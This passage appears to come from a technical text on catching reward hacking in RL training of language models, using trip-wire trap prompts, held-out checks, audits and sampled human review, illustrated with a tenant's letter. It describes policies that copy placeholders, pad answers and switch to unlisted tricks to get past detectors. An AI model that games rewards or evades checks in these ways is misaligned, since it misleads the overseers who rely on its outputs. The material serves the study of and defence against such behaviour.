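Guo and colleagues tested their intent check on trap prompts called *trip wires*. A program checks the answers for four tricks: copying a placeholder instead of filling it in, listing items without content, repeating a character or word to reach a required count, and copying section markers without writing the sections. The *hack rate* is the share of trap prompts where the answer uses at least one of the tricks listed for that prompt.

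For the tenant's letter, a trap prompt could ask for a greeting in the form "Dear [landlord's name]" and give the name elsewhere in the request. If the answer still contains the square brackets, the policy has copied the form without doing the task.

The intent check roughly halved the hack rate. Guo and colleagues kept the trip wires out of the reward because a policy trained on them could learn to avoid the detector.

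A low hack rate means only that a policy rarely uses the tricks on the list. Lyu and colleagues' policies switched to another trick when a rule blocked the first. If a policy switched from copying placeholders to an unlisted trick, such as writing vague sentences that suit any tenant, its hack rate would fall even though its letters had not improved.

### Reward the check or keep it back

Suppose a developer's program finds unfilled placeholders in half of the policy's letters. If the developer adds the result to the reward, the policy will probably stop leaving placeholders. But a placeholder rate of zero could then mean either that the letters are complete or that the policy has learned to write "the landlord" wherever the name should go. If the developer keeps the result out of the reward, it remains independent evidence, but nothing in training discourages the placeholders.

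It can be right to keep a check out of the reward or to include it. In Helff and colleagues' experiment with the trains, the renaming test exposed the exploit when they kept the test out of the reward, and prevented the exploit when they used the test as the reward. The test was hard to pass without finding a real rule. A search for square brackets is much easier to get around, so it is less useful as a reward and loses more of its value as evidence when it is used in training.

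In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. They compare two worlds with the same policy and verifier, where the accepted answers are all correct in one world but include some wrong ones in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training goes the same way and leaves the same records. A monitor that has only those records can't distinguish the two worlds, however much data it collects.

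The proof assumes that there is no evidence outside the verifier about which accepted answers are correct, so it doesn't conflict with the success of the log-reading agent. The agent's language model could already tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, and could detect that a paragraph of self-praise doesn't help a patient. Its judgment is also outside evidence, but it comes from another model and can be wrong.

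Moya and colleagues then added outside evidence from *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. The model had already learned from its fine-tuning examples to copy the hint sometimes.

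With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers' correction pushes the policy away from errors found in audits and is designed not to slow the growth in accepted answers. With this correction, 97.2% of test answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited during training, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter were audited.

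A program can audit digits in a fraction of a second, but a housing adviser would have to read the letters. If a training step produced 256 acceptable letters, auditing a quarter of them would mean reading 64 per step, or 19,200 over 300 steps. A developer could have a model read them instead, but it would make mistakes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets its judges' alarm thresholds to allow a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, 256 honest letters would trigger about 13 false alarms per step, and penalizing those letters would discourage good work.

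It is more practical to use different checks for the two jobs. Tests that are quick to run and hard to cheat can go into the reward, which has to score every answer. For the letter, these include looking up the cited laws and calculating the deadline. Slower tests can stay out of the reward and run occasionally. Yang and colleagues did this with their reference judge, which scored the policy every 20 steps. The self-internalization gap, trip wires and the log-reading agent can also stay out of the reward.

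The held-out tests should rest on different evidence from the reward. A second program that looks up laws in the same database will miss the same irrelevant citations as the first. A developer who keeps redesigning the reward until a held-out test finds no problems has also fitted the design to that test. The effect is much weaker than that of training on the test directly, but after many rounds the developer needs new prompts or new readers. When a trip wire reveals a trick, the developer could train on some prompts of that kind and keep others back, to see whether the policy has dropped the trick or only learned to recognise the training prompts.

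Human readers are practical in this role because they can work from a sample. If an exploit appears in 2% of letters, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. An adviser could read 150 letters at a few points in a training run, but would also need each tenant's original request, because a letter that ignores what the tenant asked can look good on its own.
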